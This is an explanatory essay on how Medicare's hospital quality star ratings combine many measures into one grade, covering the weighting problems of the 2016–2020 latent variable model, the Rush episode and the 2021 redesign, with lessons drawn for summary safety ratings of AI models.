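# What hospital quality star ratings teach about summary safety ratings for AI models

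## What a summary rating is and how one is built

A summary rating, which researchers also call a composite, is a single grade, star count or number that summarizes performance on many measures. The Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating, a prominent American example, gives most US hospitals one to five stars. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare insurance for older and disabled Americans, publishes it once a year on a website for patients. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), the current stars draw on 52 measures, among them death rates, infections, readmissions and patient survey answers. Nursing homes, health plans and family practices get similar grades.

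The case for a single grade starts with the number of measures. CMS now reports more than 150 for hospitals, according to its *Hospital Quality Initiative Public Reporting*, and few patients will read 150 figures before an operation. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement* (McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who face too many factors in a decision tend to take shortcuts that may not serve them. *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance* (Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen, 2015) adds other users: executives who compare their hospital with the best ones, policymakers who pick hospitals for a network, and payers who want to reward better care. Payers have little choice but to combine the measures, since a bonus formula has to produce one amount. Shwartz and colleagues concede that a composite doesn't help a hospital find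 what to fix, so it has to go back to the separate measures for that.

The US government began publishing hospital death rates partly by accident. In March 1986 the New York Times disclosed that the Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, held printouts of the rates meant for its own reviewers. The agency decided that freedom of information law required it to release them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22 California Facilities Had Higher Than Expected Figures*. By December 1987 it was publishing death rates for 5,971 hospitals, though Congress's auditor, GAO, warned that nobody had rigorously checked how many hospitals the analysis classified correctly. The releases stopped in the 1990s, after critics complained that officials did little to adjust for how sick each hospital's patients were, according to California Healthline's *Federal Agency Posts Hospitals’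 Cardiac Death Rates Online*. CMS tried again in 2005 with the Hospital Compare website, which initially reported ten measures of whether hospitals gave recommended treatments. It added death rates in June 2007, this time adjusted for patients' condition, and overall star ratings in July 2016.

### From many measures to one grade

People who build ratings follow roughly the same seven steps. Much of the work is arithmetic, but at every step someone also decides what good care is or who should be held responsible for bad results.

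The builder first picks the measures, and convenience strongly influences the choice because a rating needs figures that most hospitals already collect. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018), in *The problem with composite indicators*, found that 15 of 57 measures in the Medicare stars concerned heart and circulatory disease, as did half of the 16 death and readmission measures, which carried high weights. A rating can therefore give heart disease more weight than cancer without anyone deciding that it matters more. Other measures depend on how thoroughly a hospital checks for problems. Shwartz and colleagues give the example of blood clots after surgery. A hospital that screens more patients finds more clots and reports a worse rate, so a rating that includes such a measure will make some careful hospitals look bad.

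The next step is risk adjustment, which corrects an outcome for how sick the patients already were. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* lists the usual factors as age, other illnesses and severity. A statistical model uses them to predict how many of a hospital's patients would die if its care were average. If the model predicts 40 deaths and 30 patients die, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.75, which is better than average. It is hard to decide which differences between patients to adjust for. Medicare's readmission measures made no allowance for patients' social circumstances, so, as Barclay and colleagues note, a hospital in a poor district could lose stars for reasons outside its control. But adjusting for poverty holds hospitals that treat poor patients to a lower standard, and if those patients do get worse care, the adjusted figures may no longer show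 it.

Death ratios, survey scores and waiting times cannot go into one sum until they share a scale. The usual method of standardization is the z-score:

z = (hospital's result − average of all hospitals) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely hospitals differ. In an example from Shwartz and colleagues, a hospital gives one recommended treatment to 86% of eligible patients, against an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 8 points, so its z-score is 2. It gives another to 76%, against an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 16 points, so its z-score is 1. The hospital is 16 points above average on both treatments, but the first lead counts twice as much because hospitals differ less on that treatment. When a lower figure is better, as with infections, the builder flips the sign of the z-score.

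Z-scores also grade hospitals on a curve. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, looked at the time patients spend in emergency departments, where the average hospital had a median of 151 minutes. A hospital with that median gets a z-score of 0, which makes it look average. The researchers then built a scale based on how long a visit should take, with 100 points for anything under 120 minutes and almost none beyond 600. On that scale, the same hospital earns 99 points. The designer of a rating has to choose whether to tell patients which hospitals are better than others or which are good enough.

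The builder then groups the standardized measures into domains and scores each domain. CMS has five: mortality, safety of care, readmission, patient experience, and timely and effective care. A hospital's domain score is the simple average of its standardized measures in that domain, so the grouping affects how much each measure counts. In 2026 the safety domain has eight measures and patient experience has fifteen, and each of these domains makes up 22% of the total score. For a hospital that reports everything, one safety measure is worth 2.75% of the total and one patient experience measure about 1.5%. Averaging within a domain can also hide a bad result. The safety domain, for example, combines complications of hip and knee surgery with bloodstream infections from catheters, and Barclay and colleagues suspect that the two have little to do with each other.

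The domain weights are a more visible choice. CMS gives timely and effective care 12% and the other four domains 22% each, and the 2022 analysis found no accepted standard to justify those figures. England's National Health Service instead weights the questions in its patient experience score equally because, it says, no objective evidence supports any other weighting. Barclay and colleagues reply that none supports equal weights either.

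Weighting each kind of adverse event by its share of all a hospital's events, on the theory that common harms deserve the most attention, can worsen the hospital's score when it prevents harm. Shwartz and colleagues imagine a hospital with three kinds of event: 20 among 100 patients at risk, 40 among 60, and 20 among 40. Its combined rate is 0.508, and lower is better. If the hospital prevents ten events of the first kind, its combined rate rises to 0.538, because the other two kinds, which have higher rates, now make up more of the total. Weights from national totals avoid this problem, but they still reflect how common events are rather than how harmful they are. A federal patient safety composite once gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery.

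Many hospitals are too small or too specialized to have every figure, so a builder must decide how to handle missing data. If a hospital has no safety measures, CMS drops that domain and scales up the rest, so that a weight of 22% becomes about 28%. This is the same as assuming that the hospital's safety equals its weighted average on the other domains. A builder can also impute, meaning fill in a value by some other rule, or withhold the grade. CMS withholds it unless a hospital has at least three measures in each of at least three domains, one of which must be mortality or safety. Under this rule, 3,203 of 4,569 hospitals had stars in 2026, according to CMS. Each method involves a choice about who gets the benefit of the doubt, and builders often don't explain that choice. Of 325 publications that developed a health care composite, only 52 got full marks from McDonnell and colleagues for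 explaining how they handled missing data.

Finally, the builder divides the scores into grades. CMS groups hospitals by the number of domains they report, then uses k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts the hospitals in each group into five clusters with similar scores. Hospitals in the top cluster of their group get five stars. The grades aren't tied to a fixed standard of care, so a hospital can lose a star because others in its group improved.

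Cut-offs also make small differences look large. Shwartz and colleagues describe a rating of 112 nursing homes for veterans. Of the five homes that barely made four stars, four had a more than 40% chance of belonging at three or below. For the hospital stars, Barclay and colleagues cite simulations in which about 30% of hospitals change rating from one year to the next by chance alone. A builder could print a range instead, but "between two and four stars" is not much help to someone choosing a hospital. Most builders print a single grade without the uncertainty.

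### An estimate or an index

Behind these steps lies a question about what the final number is supposed to be. One answer is that quality is a real, hidden property of a hospital, and that good care shows up in all its measures, much as a student's ability in mathematics shows up in every mathematics test. Statisticians call a score of this kind reflective. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, write the model as

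yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where yᵢ is the result on measure i, η is the hidden quality, εᵢ is error, and λᵢ, the loading, is how strongly the measure moves with the hidden quality. If this picture is right, the measures should correlate, because they share a cause. Dropping one of them loses some precision and leaves the meaning of the score alone.

The other answer is that the score is an index, and that people define it by deciding what goes in. Socioeconomic status is the stock example. Income, education and occupation make up a person's status, and nobody supposes that some hidden status causes all three. The equation for such a formative score runs the other way:

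η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

Here the measures x produce the score, the γs are their weights, and ζ covers whatever the measures leave out. The measures don't have to correlate, and removing one changes what the score means.

The choice between the reflective and formative models decides whether statistics can supply the weights. Under the reflective model they can, because the loadings can be estimated from the correlations among measures. A measure that correlates strongly with the others is a good gauge of the hidden quality and gets a high weight, while one that correlates weakly is mostly noise. Medicare set the weights within its domains this way from 2016 to 2020, using a latent variable model. The same procedure makes no sense under the formative model. If infection rates are unrelated to death rates and survey answers, a reflective model will give infection rates almost no weight, yet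 that independence may be the reason to include them, since no other measure would reveal the problem.

Avila and colleagues report that, for certain scores, some experts consider data analysis neither necessary nor appropriate for setting weights and think the purpose of the instrument should determine them. The weights also cannot be estimated from the formative equation alone, because it has more unknowns than the data can determine. Researchers can solve this by adding at least two further measures that the score is supposed to *cause*, but the result then depends on which measures they choose.

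Hospital measures mostly fit the formative model. Shwartz and colleagues observe that quality measures from different domains usually correlate weakly, which is why most health composites are formative. Even if a builder trusts a reflective model within each domain, someone still has to choose the weights for combining the domains.

### Two hospitals, three winners' rules

Take two invented hospitals with z-scores in three domains. Higher is better throughout, so a mortality score of 1.0 means fewer deaths than average.

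| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Safety | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Patient experience | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Equal weights** | **0.20** | **0.17** |
| **Half the weight on safety** | **−0.10** | **0.20** |
| **Worst domain decides** | **−1.0** | **0.1** |

With equal weights, A leads because its low death rate and satisfied patients make up for its poor safety, which specialists call offsetting. With half the weight on safety and a quarter on each of the other domains, B leads comfortably. B also leads if each hospital is rated by its worst domain, a rule that allows no offsetting. Even a small change in the weights can reverse the order. If the other two domains share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once safety counts for more than 35%, and equal weighting already gives safety 33%.

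More data on the two hospitals would not settle which rule is right, because patients who see the same grade can have different priorities. Someone who needs a risky operation might reasonably choose A for its survival record, while someone having a routine procedure might care more about avoiding an infection.

There are now also single safety grades for AI companies and AI models. Their builders go through the same steps, from choosing measures to setting the final cut-offs.

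## Medicare's hospital stars, 2016 to 2020: weights set by a latent variable model

The latent variable model that CMS used from July 2016 until 2020 set only the weights inside each domain. People still chose the measures, the domains and the domain weights. In *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, Adelman (2020) gives two reasons for using the model. Hospitals and other interested parties could accept a weight for mortality as a whole, but nobody had a principled way to weight the individual measures inside a domain. CMS also expected to add and drop measures often, and a model could produce new weights each time without another debate.

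In 2019 the stars were based on 57 measures in seven domains. Four domains counted for 22% each, and the other three shared the remaining 12%. The number of measures in each domain in the table comes from *CMS updates overall hospital star ratings*, in Becker's Hospital Review. It describes the December 2017 release, which also used 57 measures. The last column shows the weight each measure would have had if all the measures in its domain had counted equally.

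| Domain | Measures | Domain weight | Weight per measure, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 7 | 22% | 3.1% |
| Safety of care | 8 | 22% | 2.8% |
| Readmission | 9 | 22% | 2.4% |
| Patient experience | 11 | 22% | 2.0% |
| Effectiveness of care | 10 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Timeliness of care | 7 | 4% | 0.6% |
| Efficient use of medical imaging | 5 | 4% | 0.8% |

CMS fitted a separate model for each domain to score hospitals, took a weighted average of each hospital's domain scores, and sorted the averages into five star ratings by k-means clustering. The domain weights were modified from those in a Medicare program that bases part of hospitals' pay on their results, according to YNHHSC/CORE's *Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Period* (2017). YNHHSC/CORE is the Yale research center that developed the method under contract to CMS.

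### How a loading becomes a weight

For measure k at hospital h, CMS's model is the reflective equation with the measure's average, μₖ, added:

yₖₕ = μₖ + λₖqₕ + εₖₕ

Here qₕ is the hospital's hidden quality, λₖ is again the loading, and the noise εₖₕ has variance σₖ². The model assumes that hidden quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in any other. It therefore attributes any correlation between two measures to hidden quality. For standardized measures, the model predicts that the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Fitting the model means finding loadings whose products come close to the correlations in the data.

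A hospital's domain score is the most probable value of q given its results. If its standardized results are zₖ, the most probable q is the one that makes this sum smallest:

q² + Σ (zₖ − λₖq)² ÷ σₖ²

The first term holds the estimate near the average unless the results pull it away. The second penalizes a q that predicts the results badly, and the penalty is heavier for measures with little noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

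q̂ = [Σ (λₖ/σₖ²) zₖ] ÷ [1 + Σ (λₖ²/σₖ²)]

The divisor is the same for every measure, so a measure's weight is proportional to its loading divided by its noise variance. Adelman reaches the same result in matrix form.

A standardized measure has a total variance of 1, so a measure with loading λ has a noise variance of 1 − λ². Its weight is therefore proportional to λ/(1 − λ²), which grows very fast as the loading approaches 1. This ratio is 0.10 for a loading of 0.1, 0.67 for 0.5, 4.74 for 0.9, and almost 25 for 0.98.

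Suppose a domain has eight measures, one with a loading of 0.9 and seven with loadings of 0.1. The first measure gets 87% of the weight and each of the others less than 2%. Suppose also that a hospital is one standard deviation above average on the first measure, one below on a second and exactly average on the other six. After division, the first measure adds 0.888 to its score and the second subtracts 0.019, so it scores about +0.87. If the loadings of those two measures were swapped, the hospital would score about −0.87 with no change in its care.

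In a domain that counts for 22%, that swing of 1.74 moves the overall score by 0.38. *FHA Quality Initiatives* (Rask, 2018), a talk to Florida hospitals by the data chief of a Medicare contractor, included a preview report for a two-star hospital whose overall score was −0.29, compared with a national average of −0.02. A gain of 0.38 would have raised that hospital's score to 0.09, above the average.

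CMS's calculation also gave extra influence to results based on many patients, so the formula above is exact only for a hospital with average patient numbers. Any shares calculated from CMS's loadings are approximate.

### Negative loadings and unfinished arithmetic

A measure that correlates negatively with the others in its domain gets a negative loading and so a negative weight, which means that a hospital loses points by improving on it. In July 2016 three measures had negative loadings: infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, at −0.007, and two measures of unnecessary scans, at −0.01 and −0.02. YNHHSC/CORE conceded that this looked wrong but argued that it made little difference, since none of the three loadings differed significantly from zero.

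That reply is fair about lost points. If one measure dominated the score the way PSI did, as in the example above, a loading of −0.007 would lower a hospital's score by about a thousandth of a point for each standard deviation of improvement. But the hospital would also gain nothing for improving. A loading that close to zero meant that *C. difficile* infections, which can kill, had almost no effect on the safety score.

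The final step, k-means clustering, had a simpler fault. The method starts from provisional clusters and reassigns hospitals repeatedly until no hospital changes cluster, but CMS's program stopped after one pass, the software's default setting. In YNHHSC/CORE's test on data from December 2016, running the clustering to completion changed the stars of 903 of 3,629 hospitals, or one in four. Quality Reporting Center's *Star Ratings National Provider Call* (2017) records that CMS adopted the fix for the December 2017 release. CMS also stopped trimming extreme scores and began leaving hospitals with too little data out of the clustering. Together, the three changes raised the number of five-star hospitals in the test data from 83 to 390.

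Advisory Board (2018), a health care research and consulting firm, counted 1,716 hospitals whose stars changed between the previous update and this release, 49% of those rated both times. New data account for some of these changes, but the firm's count doesn't show how many.

Numerical precision was also a problem. Fitting the model required an integral over every possible value of hidden quality, which the program approximated by adding up values at fixed points. YNHHSC/CORE acknowledged that this technique often needs many points to be accurate. It proposed a second stage of calculation that places the points where they matter most, and by 2019 it had a formula that avoids the approximation. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, wouldn't endorse the formula without seeing test results.

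### One measure for a whole domain

None of these repairs dealt with the weights inside the safety domain, where PSI-90, the Patient Safety and Adverse Events Composite, dominated every release up to December 2017. PSI-90 is itself a summary rating that combines ten complication rates. Eight are specific to surgery, and the other two are pressure ulcers and falls that break a hip. CMS calculates PSI-90 from the bills that hospitals submit. The American Hospital Association's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), a reply to a CMS consultation, objects that bills leave out much of a patient's history and risk.

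According to YNHHSC/CORE's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), PSI-90 historically had a loading above 0.90, while no other safety measure had a loading above 0.20. In February 2019 the loadings were 0.90 for PSI-90, 0.20 for complications after hip and knee replacement, and between 0.01 and 0.07 for six kinds of infection. By the formula above, PSI-90 had about 92% of the weight in the safety domain, and the six infection measures together had about 4%. PSI-90 alone accounted for around a fifth of a hospital's overall score, nearly as much as all seven mortality measures together.

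The imbalance also affected hospitals that didn't report every measure. With the February 2019 loadings, a hospital that reports only PSI-90 and beats the average by one standard deviation gets a safety score of about 0.90. A hospital that reports only the six infection measures and beats the average by one standard deviation on each gets about 0.21, because the model treats its good results as mostly noise and pulls its score toward the average.

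The mortality domain used the same model without this problem. Its loadings ranged from 0.3 to 0.75, and none moved by more than 0.05 between releases. Applying the formula to the loadings in Rask's preview report gives heart failure deaths the largest share of the domain's weight, about 24%, and deaths after surgical complications the smallest, about 5%. Hospitals with low death rates for heart failure also tend to have low death rates for pneumonia, so it is at least plausible to assume a shared cause.

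### Rush loses two stars

In May 2018 Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned from its preview of the July ratings that it would drop from five stars to three. According to Adelman, it had improved on many measures. Rush's analysts rebuilt CMS's model to find out why the rating was dropping. Butler reports in *Chicago Hospital Finds Glitch in Medicare's Hospital Compare Statistical Calculations* that the University of Chicago's hospital system, the University of Virginia's and the Association of American Medical Colleges contributed to the work.

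The analysts found that complications after hip and knee replacement, a measure that covers far fewer patients, had replaced PSI-90 as the dominant measure. Rush said the leading measure made up about 98% of the safety score both before and after the switch, according to the trade publication McKnight's. On June 12 CMS announced that it would postpone the July release, and it never published those ratings.

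Becker's Hospital Review's *Rush University Medical Center* places the switch of the dominant measure in the December 2017 release, but CMS's own record points to the July 2018 preview. Between the two, CMS converted PSI-90 to ICD-10, a new set of diagnosis codes, replaced all the underlying data, lengthened the collection period from 15 to 21 months and reweighted the components by the harm they do. YNHHSC/CORE found that hospitals' safety scores in December 2017 and July 2018 correlated much less than scores from successive periods had in the past. A switch of the dominant measure between those dates would lower the correlation in this way.

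The 98% is harder to confirm. YNHHSC/CORE's 2019 table of July 2018 loadings gives 0.88 for PSI-90 and 0.20 for hip and knee complications, as if no switch had taken place. It also gives infections after hysterectomy a loading of +0.04, although YNHHSC/CORE writes elsewhere in the same document that this loading was significantly negative in July 2018. The table therefore probably shows a recalculation under the rules CMS adopted for February 2019. Its figures would put PSI-90's share at about 91%, and the extra influence of patient numbers may explain some of the difference from Rush's estimate. The switch itself has a source besides Rush. Rask told the Florida hospitals in July 2018 that weights changed from quarter to quarter, and gave PSI-90 and the hip and knee measure as the example.

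Between the December 2017 and July 2018 calculations, 73 hospitals nationwide fell by two or more stars and 79 rose by two or more. Only 30 hospitals had moved that far in either direction between December 2016 and July 2017. CMS next published ratings on February 28, 2019. PSI-90 was dominant again and Rush had four stars, according to Rush University's *Rush hospitals receive four stars*. Rush was back to five stars in January 2020, according to Rush University Medical Center's *Two Rush hospitals receive five stars for quality*.

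Rush's analysis undermines its five-star rating as much as its three-star rating, because the safety score behind each rested almost entirely on one measure. We therefore can't tell from this episode how safe Rush was or whether it deserved five stars. But insurers, who use the stars when they negotiate contracts with hospitals, could have seen a two-star drop that had more to do with how the measures were weighted than with the quality of Rush's care.

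### Weights on a knife edge

Adelman showed that a very small change in the data can cause a switch like this. For example, there might be four measures, A, B, C and D, where A correlates with B, C correlates with D, and neither pair correlates with the other. The data then have two hidden causes, but the model allows only one. It puts all the weight on the pair with the higher correlation, even if the difference is slight. If a small change in the data makes the other pair's correlation higher, all the weight moves to that pair. Adelman calls this "knife-edge" instability.

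A hospital can improve on every measure and still get a lower score. Suppose the correlation within each pair is about 0.5, and a hospital has z-scores of +1.0 on A and B and −1.0 on C and D. While the weight is on A and B, it scores about +0.94. The next year it improves relative to the average hospital on all four measures, to +1.2 on A and B and −0.5 on C and D. But the correlation between C and D is now slightly higher than the correlation between A and B, so the weight shifts to C and D and the hospital's score falls to −0.47. The hospital could not have predicted this, because the correlations depend on every hospital in the country.

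Measures can also get no weight when they all correlate with each other. In Adelman's second example, A has a correlation of 0.5 with both B and C. Under the model, each correlation is the product of two loadings, and no loading can exceed 1, so B and C must each have a loading of at least 0.5. Their correlation with each other should then be at least 0.25. If it is actually 0.2, the model can't reproduce all three correlations, and its best fit treats A as a perfect measure of hidden quality. A then gets all the weight, and B and C get none. Something similar probably happened in the safety domain, where the leading measure had a loading close to 1 and the rest had loadings near zero.

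In Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings—and How to Fix It*, Adelman compares the stars to a course in which the teacher waits until the semester is over to announce how much the quizzes, papers and tests count, and bases those weights on how the students did.

Adelman's alternative doesn't use correlations and gives each hospital its own weights. The calculation starts with the hospitals that no other hospital outperforms, which economists call the efficient frontier. It then finds the weights that bring the rated hospital as close as possible to the best scores on that frontier. If several sets of weights do equally well, it uses the one that gives the hospital its highest score. The designer of the rating limits the allowed weights in advance. Adelman keeps CMS's domain weights and requires the weights within a domain to roughly reflect how many patients each measure covers.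 He proves that, under reasonable conditions, a hospital that improves on every measure relative to all others gets a higher score, although it could still lose a star in the clustering.

Without the limits, a hospital that led the country on one measure could be on the frontier even if it came last on all the others, so people again have to decide what counts. Weights based on patient numbers, like the event-based weights that Shwartz and colleagues criticized, ignore how much harm a problem does. Patients might also find it odd that two hospitals in the same city have different weights. Still, Adelman's method offers a guarantee that CMS's did not. The choice of method matters most for small hospitals with gaps in their data. Nearly half of critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, land in a different fifth of the ranking under Adelman's method.

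### CMS's defense and the 2019 consultation

A CMS official answered the complaints by saying that when the agency updates a measure, hospitals' performance on it will change and so will their stars. That is true of any rating, but it doesn't address Rush's objection that shifting weight from one measure to another could sharply lower a hospital's rating even if its results on both had held steady.

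CMS had better arguments. Nobody at the agency picked the loadings, so nobody could accuse it of favoring measures on which certain hospitals did well. The loadings were the same for every hospital, and CMS gave them to hospitals along with their previews. The agency also argued that the stars were for patients. In December 2017 it called them a "proven healthcare consumer tool," and the American Hospital Association recalls it saying that they were never meant to guide improvement inside hospitals. The association replied that any published score will drive hospitals to act on it, and that a hospital can't act on a score it can't predict.

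In February 2019 CMS opened a public consultation, accompanied by a technical paper by YNHHSC/CORE. Much of the best evidence against the method comes from that paper's own tests.

One proposal split the safety domain into a medical half and a surgical half. The medical half, with four kinds of infection, worked well. The surgical half kept PSI-90 and was as unevenly weighted as before, with PSI-90's loading between 0.90 and 0.94. YNHHSC/CORE then tried replacing PSI-90 with its ten components, which gave the surgical half eleven measures. At first the weights looked balanced, but the loading for hip and knee complications went from 0.42 in July 2017 to 0.98 in December 2017 and back to 0.43 in July 2018. By the formula above, the measure's share of the weight would have gone from about 22% to 99% and back to 24% within a year. The expert panel that advised on the method did not support either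 version.

CMS gave more influence to results with larger denominators, meaning more patients, procedures or days of care. These denominators are very uneven in the safety domain, so YNHHSC/CORE also tested using their logarithms, which shrinks the differences. On the same February 2019 data, PSI-90's loading dropped from 0.90 to 0.13, and the loading for bloodstream infections from central lines, the catheters placed in large veins, rose from 0.01 to 0.53. PSI-90's weight fell from about 92% of the domain to about 5%, while the weight of the bloodstream infections rose from almost nothing to about 30%. A technical choice on which few patients or hospital managers would have an opinion therefore determined which measures counted most toward the safety score.

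YNHHSC/CORE also considered blending each new score with the previous one. With half the weight on the old score, only 15 hospitals would have moved by two stars or more in July 2018, instead of 152, though the model's weights would still have jumped. The expert panel, the hospital leaders and the patient representatives all opposed blending because they wanted ratings based on current data.

The longer-term ideas included a tool that would let patients set their own domain weights and an "explicit" method in which CMS would fix the weight of each measure. The American Hospital Association favored fixed weights. It admitted that someone would have to choose them and suggested surveying patients about what matters to them. It also wanted CMS to take the stars down until the agency had improved the method. The association represents the hospitals being rated and has an interest in gentler ratings,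 so its general verdict deserves some skepticism. Its specific complaint, that one or two measures leave little weight for the infection measures, matches CMS's own tables.

### Is there one thing called hospital safety?

These problems all stem from the assumption that a single hidden quality drives every measure in a domain. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, which finds the separate patterns in a set of measures. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it captures. If there is one hidden quality, the first eigenvalue should be far larger than the second. YNHHSC/CORE used a ratio of 3 as a guide. For July 2018 the ratio was about 9.5 in the mortality domain and 2.34 in the safety domain. CMS had run such checks when it first designed the stars but had not repeated them with each release. The same check would be a sensible first step for anyone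 fitting a latent variable model to AI safety benchmarks.

Nerenz, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Weighting of Measures in the Safety of Care Group*, found four underlying dimensions among the eight safety measures, while CMS's model allowed for only one. They analyzed the 674 hospitals that reported all eight measures in the December 2017 data. When they rescored one hospital with equal weights and a different allowance for its number of cases, its safety score rose from −2.35 to +1.65, according to Henry Ford Health System's *Study Identifies Potential Fix for Hospital Star Rating Program* (2019). This example shows how far a score can move, but it isn't a typical case. Nerenz worked for a hospital system and one of his co-authors for a state hospital association. The finding of four dimensions is stronger evidence because it is based on hundreds of hospitals and agrees with CMS's own eigenvalues.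 Adelman adds that across the seven domains, the leading pattern typically explained only 20% to 40% of the variation, while analysts generally look for at least 70%.

The correlations between the measures may be weak because the measures are noisy. Many hospitals have only a handful of infections a year, so chance would weaken the correlations even if a hospital's general carefulness affected every measure. When YNHHSC/CORE put the four medical infections in their own domain, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second was 51, which suggests that hospitals good at preventing one of these infections tend to be good at preventing others. But the surgical measures showed no such pattern, with a ratio of 1.5. If general carefulness exists, the eight measures together were too weak to reveal it, and the model gave the most weight to whichever measure happened to stand out.

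It makes sense that these measures would barely correlate, because keeping catheters clean is mostly the work of ward nurses, while a good hip replacement depends heavily on the surgeon and the operating team. A hospital can be excellent at one and poor at the other, and a patient would want to know about both. The safety score was a formative index, but CMS set its weights with a procedure that favors measures that correlate with one another.

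National Quality Forum's *STARS Issue Brief Reconvening 2020* (2020) reports that an expert summit in 2019 asked for simpler scoring with visible weights. In its 2021 redesign, CMS replaced the latent variable model with a simple average of the measures in each domain. The publisher U.S. News kept a related model in its ratings of hospital procedures and conditions until 2025, then switched to plain weights, which its *2025 2026 Best Hospitals Procedures Conditions Methodology* (2025) describes as easier to understand.

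## Medicare's redesign of 2021 and its safety penalty

CMS first used the new method in its April 2021 ratings. It merged three small domains (effectiveness, timeliness and imaging) into one called timely and effective care, leaving five domains in total. It also replaced the latent variable model with the plain averages already described, and began comparing each hospital only with its peer group, the hospitals that report at least three measures in the same number of domains (three, four or five).

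Hospitals can now calculate their own safety scores. A hospital that reports all eight safety measures and improves by one standard deviation on bloodstream infections from central lines adds 0.125 to its safety score, regardless of how the measures correlate that year. With the February 2019 loadings, the same improvement would have added about 0.002. PSI-90, the complications composite that once had about 92% of the weight in the safety domain, now has an eighth. As long as a hospital's set of measures stays the same, it can't have a shift in weight like the one that threatened Rush's five stars.

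A hospital's star rating is even harder to predict than its score, because the rating also depends on how the hospital's peers perform, and CMS redraws the boundaries between stars with every release.

Fixed domain weights didn't remove judgment from the method either, since adding measures to a domain reduces the weight of those already there. Patient experience had eight measures in 2025, so communication with nurses made up an eighth of the domain, or 2.75% of the total score. For 2026, CMS added five measures from a survey of outpatient surgery patients and split two combined measures into four, for a total of fifteen. Communication with nurses dropped to about 1.5% of the total score. Nobody had to justify cutting its weight by almost half, or slightly raising the combined weight of cleanliness and quietness from an eighth of the domain to two fifteenths.

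### How much the method decides

A sensitivity analysis can show how much such choices matter by repeating a calculation with other reasonable choices and comparing the results. Barclay and colleagues did this for all 3,339 hospitals rated in April 2021. They reproduced CMS's ratings from the 49 measures then in use, then changed three parts of the method, at first one at a time.

They replaced z-scores with absolute scales from 0 to 100, like the one described earlier for emergency department waits. They used factor analysis to regroup the measures into six domains, so that measures in the same domain actually moved together. They also gave CMS's five domains equal weights of 20%. The table shows how many centiles (hundredths of the ranking) the average hospital moved in its peer group's ranking, and how many hospitals got a different star rating.

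| Single change | Average move in rank | Hospitals with a different rating |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scales | 15.4 centiles | 55.4% |
| Domains from factor analysis | 6.6 centiles | 31.9% |
| Equal domain weights | 2.6 centiles | 24.5% |

The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations that varied all three choices at once. Each simulation used one of the two scales, one of the two groupings, and domain weights drawn at random from a range centered on CMS's own. On average, 51.8% of hospitals got a different rating from CMS's, and in the middle half of the simulations the figure was between 44.2% and 59.7%. Five-star hospitals lost the top rating 39.2% of the time.

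Switching to equal weights takes two points from each of four domains and gives eight to the fifth. This barely changes the ranking, yet almost a quarter of hospitals get a different rating. A hospital just below a boundary needs only a tiny increase in its score to cross it, but this can't be the whole reason. If the four boundaries between stars stayed at the same places in the ranking, the share of hospitals crossing each one would be roughly the average move, 2.6%, so only about 10% of hospitals would change rating.

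About 800 hospitals gained a star under equal weights and only about 20 lost one, according to figures from Barclay and colleagues. If the boundaries between star levels had stayed at fixed places in the ranking, a hospital could have risen only if another fell, so the boundaries must have moved as well.

K-means clustering makes this possible because it puts each boundary halfway between the average scores of two neighboring clusters. Suppose two-star hospitals average −0.30 and three-star hospitals average −0.05. The boundary is then −0.175, and a hospital that scores −0.18 gets two stars. If a new set of weights lowers the two-star average to −0.34 and leaves the three-star average unchanged, the boundary drops to −0.195 and the hospital gets three stars with the same score.

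Large moves were also uncommon, which counts in the rating's favor. Neither equal weights nor the new domains moved more than 1% of hospitals by two stars or more, though the absolute scales moved 9.9% that far. The simulation averages imply that about 9% of all hospitals moved by two stars or more. In the simulations, 79.0% of hospitals with four or five stars stayed at four or five. Barclay and colleagues conclude that the gap between the top two ratings and the bottom two may well reflect real differences in care, but that readers shouldn't assume the same of neighboring ratings. The simulations give less support for this at the bottom, where only 58.9% of hospitals with one or two stars stayed at one or two.

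The 55.4% for absolute scales shows that the choice of scale, which few patients will ever hear about, affects the stars far more than a switch to equal domain weights. It doesn't show that CMS's ratings are wrong. Absolute scales and z-scores are meant to show different things, so they ought to disagree when most hospitals do well. The researchers also had to decide for themselves what counted as good enough on each measure.

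This is also a problem for letting patients set their own weights. A website can offer a slider for each domain, but it is much harder to let users choose how to standardize 49 measures or sort them into groups.

The researchers found no public account of why CMS preferred its method to the alternatives. They contrast this with Baby-MONITOR, a composite rating for neonatal intensive care units. Its developers compared five ways of weighting and combining the measures and justified their choice by showing that all five gave similar results. A unit's score therefore depends little on the formula, though the measures themselves may not be the right ones. For the hospital stars, different methods would not give such similar results.

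### Hospitals that report different things

The hospital industry's main objection to the new method concerns missing data. The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022), based on an analysis the association commissioned from the consulting firm KNG Health, argues that the ratings still compare hospitals scored on different sets of domains. Hospitals can report at least three of the five domains in 16 combinations, and CMS rates them under all but the one that includes neither mortality nor safety. In 2021, about 74% of hospitals had scores in all five domains, and the rest were spread over the other 14 eligible combinations.

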